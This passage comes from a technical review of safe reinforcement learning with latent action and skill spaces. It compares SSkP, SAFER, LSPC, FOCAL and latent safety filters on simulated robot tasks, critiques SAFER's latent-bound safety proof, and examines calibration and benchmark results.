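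The experiments compared SSkP with three other methods. Two of them, Recovery RL and CPQ, used the same offline data as SSkP. CPQ pre-trains its policy on this data and uses a cost critic to block policy updates from potentially unsafe states. The third, SMBPO, by Thomas and colleagues, starts without offline data. It learns to predict the next state, trains on predicted sequences of 10 steps, and heavily penalises any that reach an unsafe state. It also needs a function that recognises unsafe states, whereas SSkP only needs to observe violations when they happen.

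Each method trained for a million steps in five runs. The table shows the average reward per step divided by the total number of violations, multiplied by 1,000, with the spread across runs.

| Robot | SSkP | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 28.68 ± 16.74 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 147.00 ± 37.63 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 |
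| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 5.74 ± 1.15 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

SSkP leads on three of the four robots and SMBPO leads on Ant, but the leads are small for five runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, as in the paper's plots, SSkP is ahead of the runner-up by about 1.3 standard errors on Cheetah and 1.4 on Hopper, and level with it on Humanoid. SMBPO's lead on Ant is only half a standard error. SSkP leads CPQ more clearly on Cheetah and Hopper, by about three standard errors.

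The ratio is also a questionable measure. An agent that earns 1 per step and falls 100 times scores the same as one that earns 0.1 per step and falls 10 times. SMBPO has the best ratio on Ant, although Zhang and Guo conclude from its reward curve that it failed to learn a good policy there. Their separate plots of reward and violations show that SSkP earned the most reward on Ant, Hopper and Humanoid, and about as much as Recovery RL and SMBPO on Cheetah. Its violations on Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid were comparable to those of the next-best method, leaving aside CPQ, which fell least but learned little. On these robots, SSkP mostly learns faster with a similar number of falls.

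Zhang and Guo tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time on Ant and Hopper. One variant replaced the six rounds with a single batch of 512 skills from the policy and executed the least risky. It earned less reward than the full method for the same number of violations, and on Hopper it improved quickly at first and then declined. A variant with neither predictor nor search did much worse still. The predictor therefore adds something that SPiRL's skills lack. The tests don't separate what the predictor learned offline from what it learned during practice, although SSkP did worse with less offline data.

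### The violations that the test leaves out

The offline data came from an SMBPO agent in the same four environments. Zhang and Guo trained it for 10 million steps, ten times as long as any method in the comparison, and then collected 100,000 steps of its behaviour. SSkP's skills therefore come from a robot that had already learned the same task, with the same body and hazards. This is a much easier test than Slack and colleagues set for SAFER, which had to transfer skills to new tasks.

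SSkP's count of violations also starts only after the recordings are complete. The SMBPO agent that produced them presumably fell many times while it was learning. SSkP's total includes none of those falls, whereas the total for the SMBPO competitor includes every fall in its million steps. If people had such an agent for their robot, they could use it directly instead of training another. The comparison makes more sense if the agent's recordings stand in for ones that already exist, for instance from human operators.

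The uncounted violations don't favour SSkP over Recovery RL and CPQ, which benefited from them too. Recovery RL may still have been at a disadvantage, because Thananjeyan and colleagues designed it for offline data collected to show many ways of breaking the constraint, and the recordings of a well-trained agent probably contain few.

### A filter that works for any task

SSkP's predictor learns from what followed in the data. One can also ask what would follow if the robot did its best to avoid harm. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, answer this with a world model, which is a network that predicts how the robot's observations will change after an action. An encoder turns camera images into a vector $e$, which describes the situation and not a skill. A classifier trained on observations labelled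 safe or failed computes a score $\ell(e)$, which is negative for a failure. The safety value is then

$$V(e)=\min\Big\{\ell(e),\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(e')\big]\Big\},$$

where $e'$ is the world model's prediction after action $a$. Apart from the sign, this is the worst-moment value that FOCAL uses to decide whether a state is feasible. FOCAL's critic learns it from recorded actions, whereas Nakamura and colleagues let a reinforcement learning algorithm try out actions inside the world model.

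A negative $V$ means failure is unavoidable. At run time, a filter checks each action the task policy proposes. If the predicted next value is too low, a safety policy trained to maximise $V$ takes over. The filter doesn't depend on the task, so it works with any policy or a human operator. It also checks every action, while SSkP commits to 10 at a time.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of attempts with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. Nakamura and colleagues then used a real arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 of lifts that spilled sweets, and labelled the images by hand. A badly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those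 four spills were of a single sweet. The same filter did not hinder a good policy. SSkP has no comparable evidence from a physical robot, but these tests evaluated a filter on actions, not a space of skills.

The filter also worked for Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. The filter can only prevent failures that the world model predicts, so the training data must include some unsafe behaviour. A new constraint normally requires new training as well, although *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a filter that takes as input an image of the situation to avoid.

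Errors in the world model are dangerous because the filter may rely on an escape route that doesn't exist. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain hazard. The model predicted that a car driving into the hazard would jump to a safe place on the other side. Seo and colleagues therefore train several predictors and count strong disagreement among them as a failure. In a simulated block-pulling task, 41% of attempts failed without a filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with theirs. However, their filter overrode the policy 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the original, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, instead adjust the filter's caution during operation,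 based on how wrong the model's recent predictions have been.

SSkP's search has no comparable check. If the predictor underestimates the risk of an unfamiliar skill, the search is likely to select that skill because of the error.

A filter can also be safe but useless if it refuses too many safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trace many needless refusals to the encoder. They simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block in a random place. The world model's encoder received images of the block but left it out of its output, so no classifier using that output could distinguish a free path from a blocked one. They set each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter on the world model's encoding then refused 30% of the safe actions, and adding the safety labels to the world model's training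 didn't help (32%). With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, the filter refused 16%, and the ball reached 72% of the goals instead of 39%. SAFER's safety variable also has its own encoder, although the labels reach it only through the training of the flow. SSkP avoided the problem in its tests because its predictor received the robot's state directly, but it would also need an encoder for camera images.

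## Restricting the agent to part of the latent space

SSkP's risk predictor and the safety filters evaluate every skill or action before the robot executes it. Limiting the vectors $z$ that the high-level policy may choose is a safeguard that takes less computation. SAFER needs such a limit because its flow can still produce dangerous actions. Most of these actions correspond to vectors far from the centre of the latent space, so random sampling rarely produces them, but a high-level policy trained to maximise reward can learn to choose them.

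Slack and colleagues therefore keep every coordinate of $z$ between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, where $\eta$ is the latent bound. In the steering example with the flow $f(z)=3+0.5z$, a bound of 2 keeps the angle between 2 and 4 degrees.

### SAFER's safety proposition

Slack and colleagues argue that some bound makes the agent completely safe. Their proposition is that there is an $\eta$ for which

$$\omega\big(s,f(z;s,c)\big)=0\qquad\text{for all } z\in(-\eta,\eta)\text{ and all } s, c,$$

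where $\omega$ is the violation function. If this is true, any high-level policy that stays within the bound is safe, whatever reward it pursues.

The proposition rests on two assumptions. One is that every state offers at least one safe action, which excludes a car that is already too close to a wall to stop. The other is that SAFER's training has reached its optimum, which they take to mean that every safe action has a much higher density than any unsafe action in the same state. The proof is a sketch:

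1. The latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, so vectors closer to zero have a higher density.
2. By assumption, safe actions have a much higher density than unsafe ones.
3. The flow is invertible, so each action has exactly one $z$, and the unsafe actions must have vectors much further from zero than the safe ones.
4. Some finite $\eta$ therefore separates the two groups.

The assumption about densities is too strong. A flow's density is smooth, so safe actions can be only slightly more likely than the unsafe ones next to them. The proof also has a more serious gap, which remains even if both assumptions hold.

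### Likely actions can lie far from the centre

The density of an action depends on both the distance of $z$ from zero and how much the flow stretches the space around $z$, but the proof accounts only for the distance. For a single coordinate, the density of the action is the normal density at $z$ divided by the slope of the flow there. Suppose the slope is 10 at $z=0$ and 0.1 at $z=2$. The normal density is 0.40 at $z=0$ and 0.054 at $z=2$, so the action at $z=0$ has density $0.40/10=0.04$, and the action at $z=2$ has density $0.054/0.1=0.54$, which is more than 13 times as high.

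Slopes like these can arise from ordinary data. Suppose a lorry is parked in the middle of a wide road, and half of the recorded drivers pass it on the left and half on the right. With one coordinate, an invertible flow has to keep the steering angles in order, so $z=0$ decodes to the median angle, which points straight at the lorry. The slope is steep there because the flow has to spread very little probability over the gap between the two groups. The data meet the assumption that safe angles are likely and dangerous ones unlikely, but the most dangerous angle is still at the centre of the latent space. No positive $\eta$ is therefore safe, and shrinking the bound removes the safe angles first.

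A flow with a constant slope, like the one in the steering example, doesn't have this problem. SAFER's flow has only three layers, which may limit how unevenly it stretches the space, but nothing in its training keeps the stretching even. A simple fix that matches the assumption directly would be to compute the density of each decoded action, which a flow gives exactly, and reject the action if its density is too low.

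The region's shape also doesn't match the proof. The proof ranks vectors by their distance from zero, but the bound applies to each coordinate separately, which makes the region a box. With six coordinates, a corner of the box is about 2.4 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side.

### One bound for every state

Even if unsafe actions always lay further out than safe ones, the boundary between them would differ from state to state. With one coordinate, for example, the largest safe bound would be 2.58 in a state where 99% of random draws are safe, 0.67 where half are safe, and 0.13 where 10% are safe. A single $\eta$ has to be small enough to be safe in the most dangerous state. A bound of 0.13 would remove about 90% of the behaviour (by probability) in the state where 99% of draws are safe.

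The sketch shows that the bound is finite, but not that it is above zero, which is also required. If the states include ever tighter situations, such as containers that leave ever less room around the object, the safe range can shrink towards zero. The first assumption doesn't prevent this, since it guarantees only that each state has at least one safe action, not that there is any minimum margin around that action.

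If the safety variable $c$ encodes the container's width, the decoder can map the same range of $z$ to smaller movements in a narrow container. A single bound on $z$ would then work in both wide and narrow containers, but only if training has adjusted the decoder accurately for each situation.

### Setting the bound from labelled recordings

In practice, Slack and colleagues don't try to remove every unsafe action, because this could make the bound too tight to be useful. They choose a share of unsafe actions that they are willing to accept, for instance 15%, and look for a matching $\eta$:

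1. Start with a large bound.
2. For every recorded action, safe or unsafe, infer $c$ from the preceding images and run the flow backwards to find $z$.
3. Keep the actions for which every coordinate of $z$ is within the bound.
4. Draw a sample of these in the desired proportions, such as 85% safe and 15% unsafe.
5. Set the new bound to the largest coordinate in the sample, ignoring signs.
6. Stop if at most 15% of all the recorded actions within the new bound are unsafe. Otherwise return to step 3.

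The sampling mainly affects how fast the bound shrinks. One could get a similar result by sorting the recorded actions by their largest coordinate and choosing the widest bound that meets the target. Both versions work only if the recorded actions near the centre are safer than those further out. In the lorry example, shrinking the bound would not lower the share of unsafe actions.

The 15% also depends on how many violations the engineers recorded. Suppose the region contains 850 safe and 150 unsafe actions. If they had recorded three times as many violations, it would contain 450 unsafe actions among 1,300, or about 35%, with the same decoder and the same region. The share indicates how an agent would behave only if the recordings contain safe and unsafe actions in roughly the proportions that the agent would produce.

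The procedure also pools all states and tasks. An overall share of 15% could mean 60% in a quarter of the states and none in the rest. SAFER's formal constraint limits the probability of a violation in each state separately, so meeting the pooled target doesn't satisfy it.

### Calibration and the choice of 15%

Slack and colleagues tested whether the bounds hold when the arm moves. They computed bounds for targets of 0%, 15%, 30% and 45% unsafe actions, drew actions at random within each set of bounds, and measured the share of unsafe actions in each attempt on the evaluation tasks. They report that the bounds are well calibrated, by which they mean that the measured share should stay below the target.

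This supports the procedure despite the problems with the proof, since random behaviour in the simulator doesn't depend on the mix of recorded actions. However, the test only checks an upper limit, so a bound that is much too tight would also pass. The six evaluation tasks were also among the 40 that supplied the recordings, so the test doesn't show whether a bound carries over to unfamiliar containers.

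To choose a target, they trained agents with a range of bounds on Task 5, one of the six evaluation tasks, and compared success and violations at the end of training. The best balance was close to the 15% bound. With a very tight bound, the agent committed few violations but also rarely succeeded, because it could not explore enough to find a way to lift the object out. A low violation count alone is therefore weak evidence that a bound is good, since an arm that never gets near the object won't touch the container either.

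They then used the 15% bound for training on all six tasks. Because they had chosen it on Task 5, the result for that task may slightly overstate the method's performance. Repeating the sweep on a physical robot would be unsafe, because it means training several agents with bounds that may be too loose.

### From random draws to deliberate choices

The calibration test draws actions at random, whereas a trained policy chooses them for reward. Suppose 15% of random draws within the bound are unsafe. A policy that always keeps three of the coordinates positive uses only an eighth of the region, which contains 12.5% of the draws. This eighth could lie entirely within the unsafe part, and the policy would then violate the constraint at every step while staying within the bound.

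More generally, let $p_\eta(z)$ be the density of random draws within the bound, and suppose the policy never makes any $z$ more than $k$ times as likely as these draws do. Then

$$\Pr_{\pi}(\text{violation})=\int \omega(z)\,\pi(z)\,dz\;\le\;k\int\omega(z)\,p_\eta(z)\,dz=0.15\,k,$$

where $\omega(z)$ is 1 if $z$ decodes to an unsafe action. For $k=2$ the limit is 30%, and once $k$ reaches 6.7 there is no limit at all. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for concentrating its choices, so $k$ is likely to become much larger than this during training.

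How much this matters depends on whether dangerous actions increase the reward. With the 15% bound, SAFER's agents committed violations in 0.01% to 3.4% of their training steps. In these tasks, touching the container doesn't increase the arm's reward, and a collision may delay the lift. But if a delivery car is rewarded for arriving early and the 15% includes running red lights, the reward would favor those actions.

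A rate of 15% would also be high for many real tasks. If each action independently had a 15% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action in ten would be 80%.

### LSPC's fixed range

LSPC also restricts $z$, but Koirala and colleagues set the range by hand. The conservative version draws each coordinate between $-0.25$ and $0.25$. The reward-seeking version usually has the same limits, but on seven of the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks Koirala and colleagues widened the limits to 0.6 to raise the reward, since LSPC's costs were low enough that they could rise somewhat. An engineer who has only recordings would not know how much the costs could rise.

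They keep the agent near the centre, where the decoder had the most training examples, because vectors further out are more likely to produce out-of-distribution actions. SAFER does so for a different reason.

LSPC's latent space has 32 coordinates, though, which makes the range much more restrictive than it looks. A standard normal draw falls between $-0.25$ and $0.25$ about 20% of the time, but the probability that all 32 coordinates do so at once is $0.197^{32}$, or about $3\times10^{-23}$. A typical draw lies about $\sqrt{32}=5.7$ from the centre, while even the corners of LSPC's box are only 1.4 away. Practically none of the training vectors lie inside the box if they follow the normal distribution in all 32 coordinates, even though the density is highest there.

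The decoder probably ignores many of the coordinates, because the actions have far fewer. If only two matter, the box contains about 4% of the draws, and the decoder was trained on plenty of examples there. If more matter, the decoder has to interpolate, and its output near the centre may resemble an average of the recorded actions. Averaging is harmless when the drivers all do roughly the same thing, but in the parked lorry example it again steers the car towards the lorry.

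The range matters more when an encoder searches it for reward. On an easy MetaDrive road with sparse traffic, widening the range raised both the reward and the costs of the reward-seeking version. Koirala and colleagues present the range as a useful control, because different ranges gave policies that were safe under different cost limits. However, the agent uses the same range on an empty road as it does beside a pedestrian.

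### FOCAL narrows the range near danger

FOCAL adjusts the spread of $z$ to the situation. It draws each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sigma_z(s)=\min\big(1,\max(0.1,\,-V_h(s))\big),$$

where $V_h(s)$ is the hazard critic's estimate of the worst moment ahead. An estimate of $-1$ means that no violation is in reach, and the spread is 1. At $-0.5$ the spread is 0.5. From $-0.1$ upwards, which includes every state that the critic considers infeasible, it is 0.1.

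The spread narrows long before a violation. Under FOCAL's target formula for the critic, an unavoidable violation gives a spread of 0.5 when it is 393 steps away and the minimum of 0.1 when it is about 335 steps away or closer. Keswani and colleagues recorded the estimates during 20 episodes on each of two tasks. On Hopper, the spread was at its minimum in 39% of the states, at its maximum in 11%, and in between in the other 50%. On DroneRun, it was at its minimum in 22%, at its maximum in 39%, and in between in 39%.

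FOCAL's code, like LSPC's, clips each coordinate, here to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and this second limit weakens the effect. At a spread of 1, about 62% of the coordinates fall outside this range and are set to the nearest limit. The standard deviation after clipping is 0.43, compared with 0.36 for a spread of 0.5, so the two settings differ much less than expected from the formula.

Keswani and colleagues compared the adaptive spread with three fixed ones. Each version decoded 16 candidate actions and used the critics to choose among them. The table gives the reward, then the cost. A cost above 1 counts as unsafe.

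| Spread | AntVelocity | CarGoal1 | CarRun | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 | 0.76; 0.00 | 0.62; 1.63 | 0.82; 0.00 | 0.56; 0.80 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.77; 0.00 | 0.62; 1.36 | 0.82; 0.00 | 0.56; 1.26 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.74; 0.00 | 0.59; 1.43 | 0.75; 0.00 | 0.58; 1.33 |
| Adaptive | 0.81; 0.00 | 0.61; 0.80 | 0.83; 0.00 | 0.58; 0.58 |

The adaptive version was the only one within the cost limit on all four tasks. The evidence for better safety comes mainly from CarGoal1, where every fixed spread exceeded the limit. On DroneRun, the widest fixed spread was also safe. The difference between 0.80 and 0.58 is smaller than the variation of 0.38 between training runs that Keswani and colleagues report for FOCAL on that task. On the other two tasks nothing incurred any cost, so the adaptive spread could improve only the reward.

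Staying closer to the centre with a fixed spread can also be less safe. On DroneRun, the cost rose from 0.80 to 1.33 as the spread narrowed, probably because 16 candidates drawn from a narrow region are nearly the same action, which leaves the critic little to choose from. The adaptive version also narrows the region near danger, but its candidates are more varied earlier, when it is easier to steer away.

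Keswani and colleagues also varied the number of candidates on five tasks while keeping the adaptive spread. With a single candidate, the critic can't reject anything, but the agent still stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. On Hopper, going from one candidate to 16 raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered the cost from 0.40 to zero. On the three Bullet tasks, the cost was zero with any number of candidates, so extra candidates improved only the reward. So the decoder and the narrow range provide much of the protection on these tasks.

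The adaptive range and the choice among candidates depend on the same kind of estimate, so they can fail together. If the hazard critic underestimates a danger, FOCAL samples from a wide region and can then choose an unsafe candidate. If the critic overestimates danger, FOCAL is needlessly cautious. In 9% to 32% of the steps that turned out to be safe, depending on the task, the critic rated the executed action as infeasible, which happens only if it has rated all 16 candidates infeasible. Keswani and colleagues say that FOCAL does not guarantee safety in each state.

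### Searching the region for a safe vector

A region around the centre can also be used only to keep behaviour realistic, with a separate check for safety. Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026) take this approach in *Latent Barrier Steering*, where a planner turns a latent vector with at most four coordinates into a whole path. The planner's training demonstrations include several routes to the same goal. After training, Zhang et al. add new obstacles that may block some of these routes, so no range fixed in advance could contain only safe paths.

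The planner relies on a known function $b(x)$ that is positive at safe positions and negative inside an obstacle. It decodes $z$ into a path, finds the position where $b$ is lowest, and estimates how small changes in $z$ would raise that value. It then moves $z$ just far enough to improve the path at a set rate. If the path is already improving fast enough, $z$ drifts back towards the centre. Clipping keeps $z$ within a region around the centre. A second program then shifts any points on the path that are still unsafe.

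Zhang and colleagues tested the two stages separately. The table covers one of the three obstacle layouts for each kind of task. It lists the share of planned paths that were safe, then the share that reached the goal.

| Method | Open plane | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0%; 100% | 0%; 100% | 28%; 50% |
| Changing $z$ only | 10%; 100% | 10%; 100% | 20%; 95% |
| Correcting the path only | 100%; 4% | 100%; 0% | 100%; 53% |
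| Both | 100%; 82% | 100%; 98% | 100%; 93% |

On the open plane, changing $z$ raised the median safety margin from $-1.03$ to $-0.08$, where zero means that the whole path keeps the required distance. But the margin was still negative in 84% to 90% of episodes across the three kinds of task, so the search rarely found a fully safe vector. The path correction had to fix the remaining violations, and it could reach the goal more often because it started from a safer path.

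This method can respond to an obstacle that was absent from the training data, which a fixed bound can't do. But it needs a formula for the danger, which is easy to write for an obstacle at a known position but not for the household robot's hot pot.

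## Learning new tasks with a fixed set of safe skills

On a new task, the SAFER agent learns only which skills to use. Its protection comes from the frozen decoder, the safety variable and the latent bound, rather than from a formula that defines danger. Slack and colleagues tested this on six of their simulated container tasks.

### One step of training

Each step of SAFER's training on a new task runs as follows:

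1. The encoder reads the window of recent images and outputs a distribution over the safety variable. SAFER uses the mean of this distribution as $c$.
2. The high-level policy reads the current image $s$ and draws a latent vector $z$ within the latent bound.
3. The frozen decoder computes the action $a=f(z;s,c)$.
4. The arm carries out the action, and the simulator returns a reward, the next image and a mark for any violation.
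5. Soft actor-critic updates the high-level policy from the two images, $z$ and the reward. The violation mark only goes into the final count.
6. The newest image enters the window and the oldest drops out.

The high-level policy doesn't receive $c$, so it lacks any information from earlier images that $c$ gives the decoder. The same image and $z$ can then lead to different movements, and the learning algorithm has to treat this variation as noise.

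The reward is 1 when the object comes out of the container and −1 for every step before that. Contact doesn't affect the reward, so a quick lift that scrapes the wall scores higher than a slower one that doesn't touch it.

*Safety Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* also leaves safety out of the new task, but its agent learns the skills by trial and error, guided by a safety critic, instead of from labelled recordings.

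### Six tasks modelled on the game Operation

The container tasks imitate the game Operation, in which players take objects out of holes without touching the sides. Slack and colleagues built all 40 tasks in the PyBullet simulator, each with a random object and a container of random height and width that fits it. For evaluation, they picked six of the more complex tasks and trained an agent on each for 50,000 steps.

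They compared SAFER with four other methods. Soft actor-critic learns from scratch, without any skills. PARROT is trained on safe steps from successful attempts. Contextual PARROT adds the safety variable to PARROT, which makes it SAFER without the unsafe examples. Prior-Explore learns to command the motors directly but takes 90% of its practice actions from SAFER's decoder. The table gives the success rate, then the number of violations during training.

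| Task | From scratch | PARROT | Contextual PARROT | Prior-Explore | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%; 2,045 | 0%; 6,332 | 5.0%; 5,929 | 1.8%; 6,203 | 21.0%; 610 |
| 2 | 0%; 876 | 12.8%; 307 | 24.2%; 1,576 | 1.5%; 2,240 | 87.4%; 51 |
| 3 | 0%; 1,055 | 25.7%; 13 | 27.0%; 1,039 | 3.0%; 2,867 | 89.3%; 10 |
| 4 | 0%; 2,736 | 16.1%; 541 | 0.7%; 5,056 | 1.8%; 4,525 | 28.1%; 455 |
| 5 | 0%; 2,188 | 33.9%; 2,414 | 7.3%; 2,796 | 1.1%; 4,669 | 54.4%; 1,707 |
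| 6 | 2.3%; 756 | 6.3%; 932 | 12.0%; 2,085 | 1.0%; 2,596 | 83.3%; 7 |

SAFER has the highest success rate and the fewest violations on every task. On average it succeeds in 61% of attempts, against 16% for PARROT, and it commits 73% fewer violations over the six tasks. But its success rate ranges from 89.3% on Task 3 to 21.0% on Task 1, and its lead in safety is not always clear. On Task 3, SAFER and PARROT both hardly ever touch the container. On Task 4, the difference between 455 and 541 violations is negligible because the standard deviation across runs is over 450 for both methods. SAFER's violations are highest on Task 5, where it commits only 22% fewer than learning from scratch, even though Slack and colleagues used this task to choose the 15% latent bound.

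The success rates are also less precise than they look. Slack and colleagues report standard deviations such as 0.2 next to percentages such as 87.4. These deviations are probably fractions, so that 0.2 means 20 percentage points, because success rates are unlikely to vary by only a fraction of a point across runs whose violations differ by hundreds. If so, SAFER's lead over PARROT in success is clear on Tasks 2, 3 and 6 and doubtful on Task 4.

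Learned skills can be more dangerous than none. On Task 1, PARROT touched the container 6,332 times, three times as often as the agent that learned from scratch, and never got the object out. PARROT's count varied widely between runs, but Contextual PARROT and Prior-Explore each touched the container about 6,000 times too. This is probably because recorded skills take the arm straight to the object, and therefore into the container, while an arm that starts with random motor commands spends most of its time elsewhere. On Tasks 2 to 4, PARROT had far fewer violations than the agent that learned from scratch, so whether unlabelled skills help or harm depends on the task.

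### How much of the safety comes from the decoder

Prior-Explore uses the same decoder as SAFER but had the most violations in total, 23,100 compared with SAFER's 2,840. On Task 6, Prior-Explore had 2,596 violations and SAFER had 7. So SAFER's decoder still produces many unsafe actions when a method samples from it, and something else must have kept SAFER's agent away from them.

The latent bound is one candidate if Prior-Explore samples without it, but Slack and colleagues don't say whether it does. However, even if all of Prior-Explore's violations came from the decoder, at most 14% of the decoder's actions were unsafe on any task. If Prior-Explore did sample without the bound, a 15% bound could have passed the calibration test on average without excluding anything.

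The other possible explanation is the reward. Learning the task may have made the arm safer, because an arm that lifts the object cleanly no longer bumps into the walls. SAFER's agent had at most 51 violations on each of the three tasks where it learned to lift the object out more than 80% of the time, and at least 455 on each of the other three. Slack and colleagues suggest the reverse, that removing unsafe behaviour makes the task easier to learn. Both could be true. PARROT's policy learned from the same reward with much less success, so SAFER's decoder does seem to help. But these tasks can't show how SAFER would do when the most rewarding behaviour is also unsafe.

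The comparison also lacks a method that learns from the unsafe examples in a different way. PARROT and its contextual version use the labels only to discard data. Slack and colleagues left out safe reinforcement learning methods because learning from scratch made no progress in 50,000 steps, and because many of them need to observe the constraint during training. Recovery RL needs this too, but it would have been a useful comparison because it also learns from recorded violations. Zhang and Guo later compared SSkP with Recovery RL, but not with SAFER.

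### Removing parts of SAFER

SAFER extends PARROT's training with the safety variable and the term that lowers the density of unsafe actions. Slack and colleagues tested the term without the variable on Tasks 2 and 5. Together with the main results, this test covers all four combinations of the two additions. The table lists the success rate on Task 2, then on Task 5.

| | Without the safety variable | With the safety variable |
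|---|---|---|
| Safe examples only | 12.8%; 33.9% | 24.2%; 7.3% |
| Safe and unsafe examples | Under 10%; under 10% | 87.4%; 54.4% |

On Task 5, either addition alone made the agent perform worse than PARROT, but both together made it perform better. Slack and colleagues write that SAFER reaches at least 60% on both tasks in this test, but their results table gives 54.4% for Task 5. The conclusion still holds, because the version without the safety variable never got above 10%.

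Contextual PARROT, which has the safety variable $c$ but is trained without unsafe examples, had more violations than PARROT on five of the six tasks and 75% more in total. This fits the suspicion that nothing makes $c$ encode danger without such examples.

These comparisons change more than one thing at a time, though. Slack and colleagues trained SAFER's flow using gradient descent with momentum, but used the Adam optimiser for PARROT's and Contextual PARROT's. SAFER's agent also had the latent bound. PARROT's flow is invertible too, so they could have computed a bound for it from the same labelled recordings, but they report no such test. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between SAFER and Contextual PARROT is due to the unsafe term.

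They also trained PARROT on all steps from successful attempts, including the unsafe ones. Success fell and violations rose. PARROT makes every action in its training data more likely, so unsafe examples help only a method that handles them differently from safe ones.

### Whether the tasks were new

Slack and colleagues write that they collected training data from all 40 tasks and chose six of them for evaluation. Read literally, this means the decoder had already trained on recordings of the same objects in the same containers. They don't say whether they removed these recordings before training. If the data were spread evenly, each task would have supplied about 25,000 recorded steps.

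The comparison with PARROT is still fair in this respect, because both methods used recordings of the same tasks. But the results may only show that a new high-level policy can learn a task that the decoder already covers. A household robot would also need to handle newly bought pans that appear in no recording. Training the skills on 34 tasks and testing on the other six would show whether they work with new containers. It would not show whether they work with a different kind of hazard, because touching the container is the only violation in all 40 tasks.

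### Passing on safety as information

A frozen decoder limits what the agent can do. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves every action available and gives the agent an estimate of how soon it will reach an unsafe state. A steps-to-cost model takes the current state and outputs the probability that this will happen in 1 to 4 steps, in 5 to 8 steps and so on, up to 40 or 80 steps. The agent receives these probabilities together with the state.

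The labels come from the agent's own practice. If the agent hits a hazard seven steps after a state, that state gets the label 7. If the attempt ends without a hazard, every state in it gets the maximum label. The same labels could come from old recordings with marked violations, although Mani and colleagues didn't try this.

They want to prevent early penalties from making an agent too cautious to learn. In a small grid world, an agent on an island had to reach a goal without stepping into water. After a few failures, it rated every square as bad and moved back and forth between two or three of them. When its input included the distance to the nearest water, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

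The transfer test used two Safety Gym tasks. In PointButton1, a simulated robot presses buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. In PointGoal1, it drives to a goal past hazardous areas. The researchers trained the steps-to-cost model on the button task and reused it on the goal task with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm that receives costs as it learns.

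With the model frozen and a new policy, the agent learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than with plain CPO. But a model trained from scratch on the goal task gave better final results, because the hazards are distributed differently in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the old model on the new task removed this disadvantage, and the agent still met the limit sooner than when starting from scratch. When Mani and colleagues transferred the policy as well, the frozen model again sped up learning, and fine-tuning improved both learning speed and safety. The frozen model also worked for cost limits other than the one used on the button task.

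This evidence comes from only one pair of tasks, and the robot has the same body in both. Still, the goal task was new to the steps-to-cost model, while it is unclear whether SAFER's six tasks were new to its decoder. The frozen model's result also suggests that SAFER may have trouble with new tasks, because its decoder and safety variable can't adapt to them.

The extra information mostly helps the agent earn reward. When both the model and the policy started from scratch on the goal task, CPO's return rose from 6.25 to 11.63, while its costs fell only from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps of training, still above the limit of 1. The agent can still drive into a hazard that the model has identified. The method also needs a cost signal on the new task, while SAFER does not. In addition, the model can't predict dangers beyond its horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track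 that ends in an unsafe state. The agent can't avoid that state once it enters the track, but the model rates the entrance as safe.

### Physical robots and larger models

All tests of SAFER, LSPC, FOCAL, SSkP and the skills that Lin and Brown learned from preferences have been in simulation. None involved a vision-language-action model (a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements) or a language model that uses tools. The closest is Lin and Brown's small experiment with replies about pets.

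The two-level structure itself works on physical robots. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) trained a high-level policy to choose the random noise that a frozen diffusion model turns into actions through many small corrections. After about 40 attempts, a real arm's success at putting a cube in a bowl rose from 2 of 10 trials to 9 of 10. They also applied the same method to π0, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters. Its success rose from 5 of 20 trials to 18 of 20 at switching on a toaster, and from 15 to 19 at putting a spoon on a plate.

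Wagenmaker and colleagues used no safety labels, and adding them in SAFER's way would take some work. SAFER uses its flow to get the exact density of each action and the latent vector behind it. These take more computation to get from a diffusion model, and Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that several noise vectors can lead to the same action. They also report that flows have performed poorly in robotics, so flows may not suit a real robot even though they make SAFER's method easy.

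Steering also tends to leave the region on which the decoder trained. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, repeated the method on a simulated running robot with only a very loose limit on the noise. The high-level policy chose larger and larger vectors, and performance dropped. Their own method draws normal noise $\epsilon$ and adds a learned shift $\Delta$, with a limit on the shift's average squared length:

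$$w=\epsilon+\Delta(s,\epsilon),\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta(s,\epsilon)\|^2\le\delta.$$

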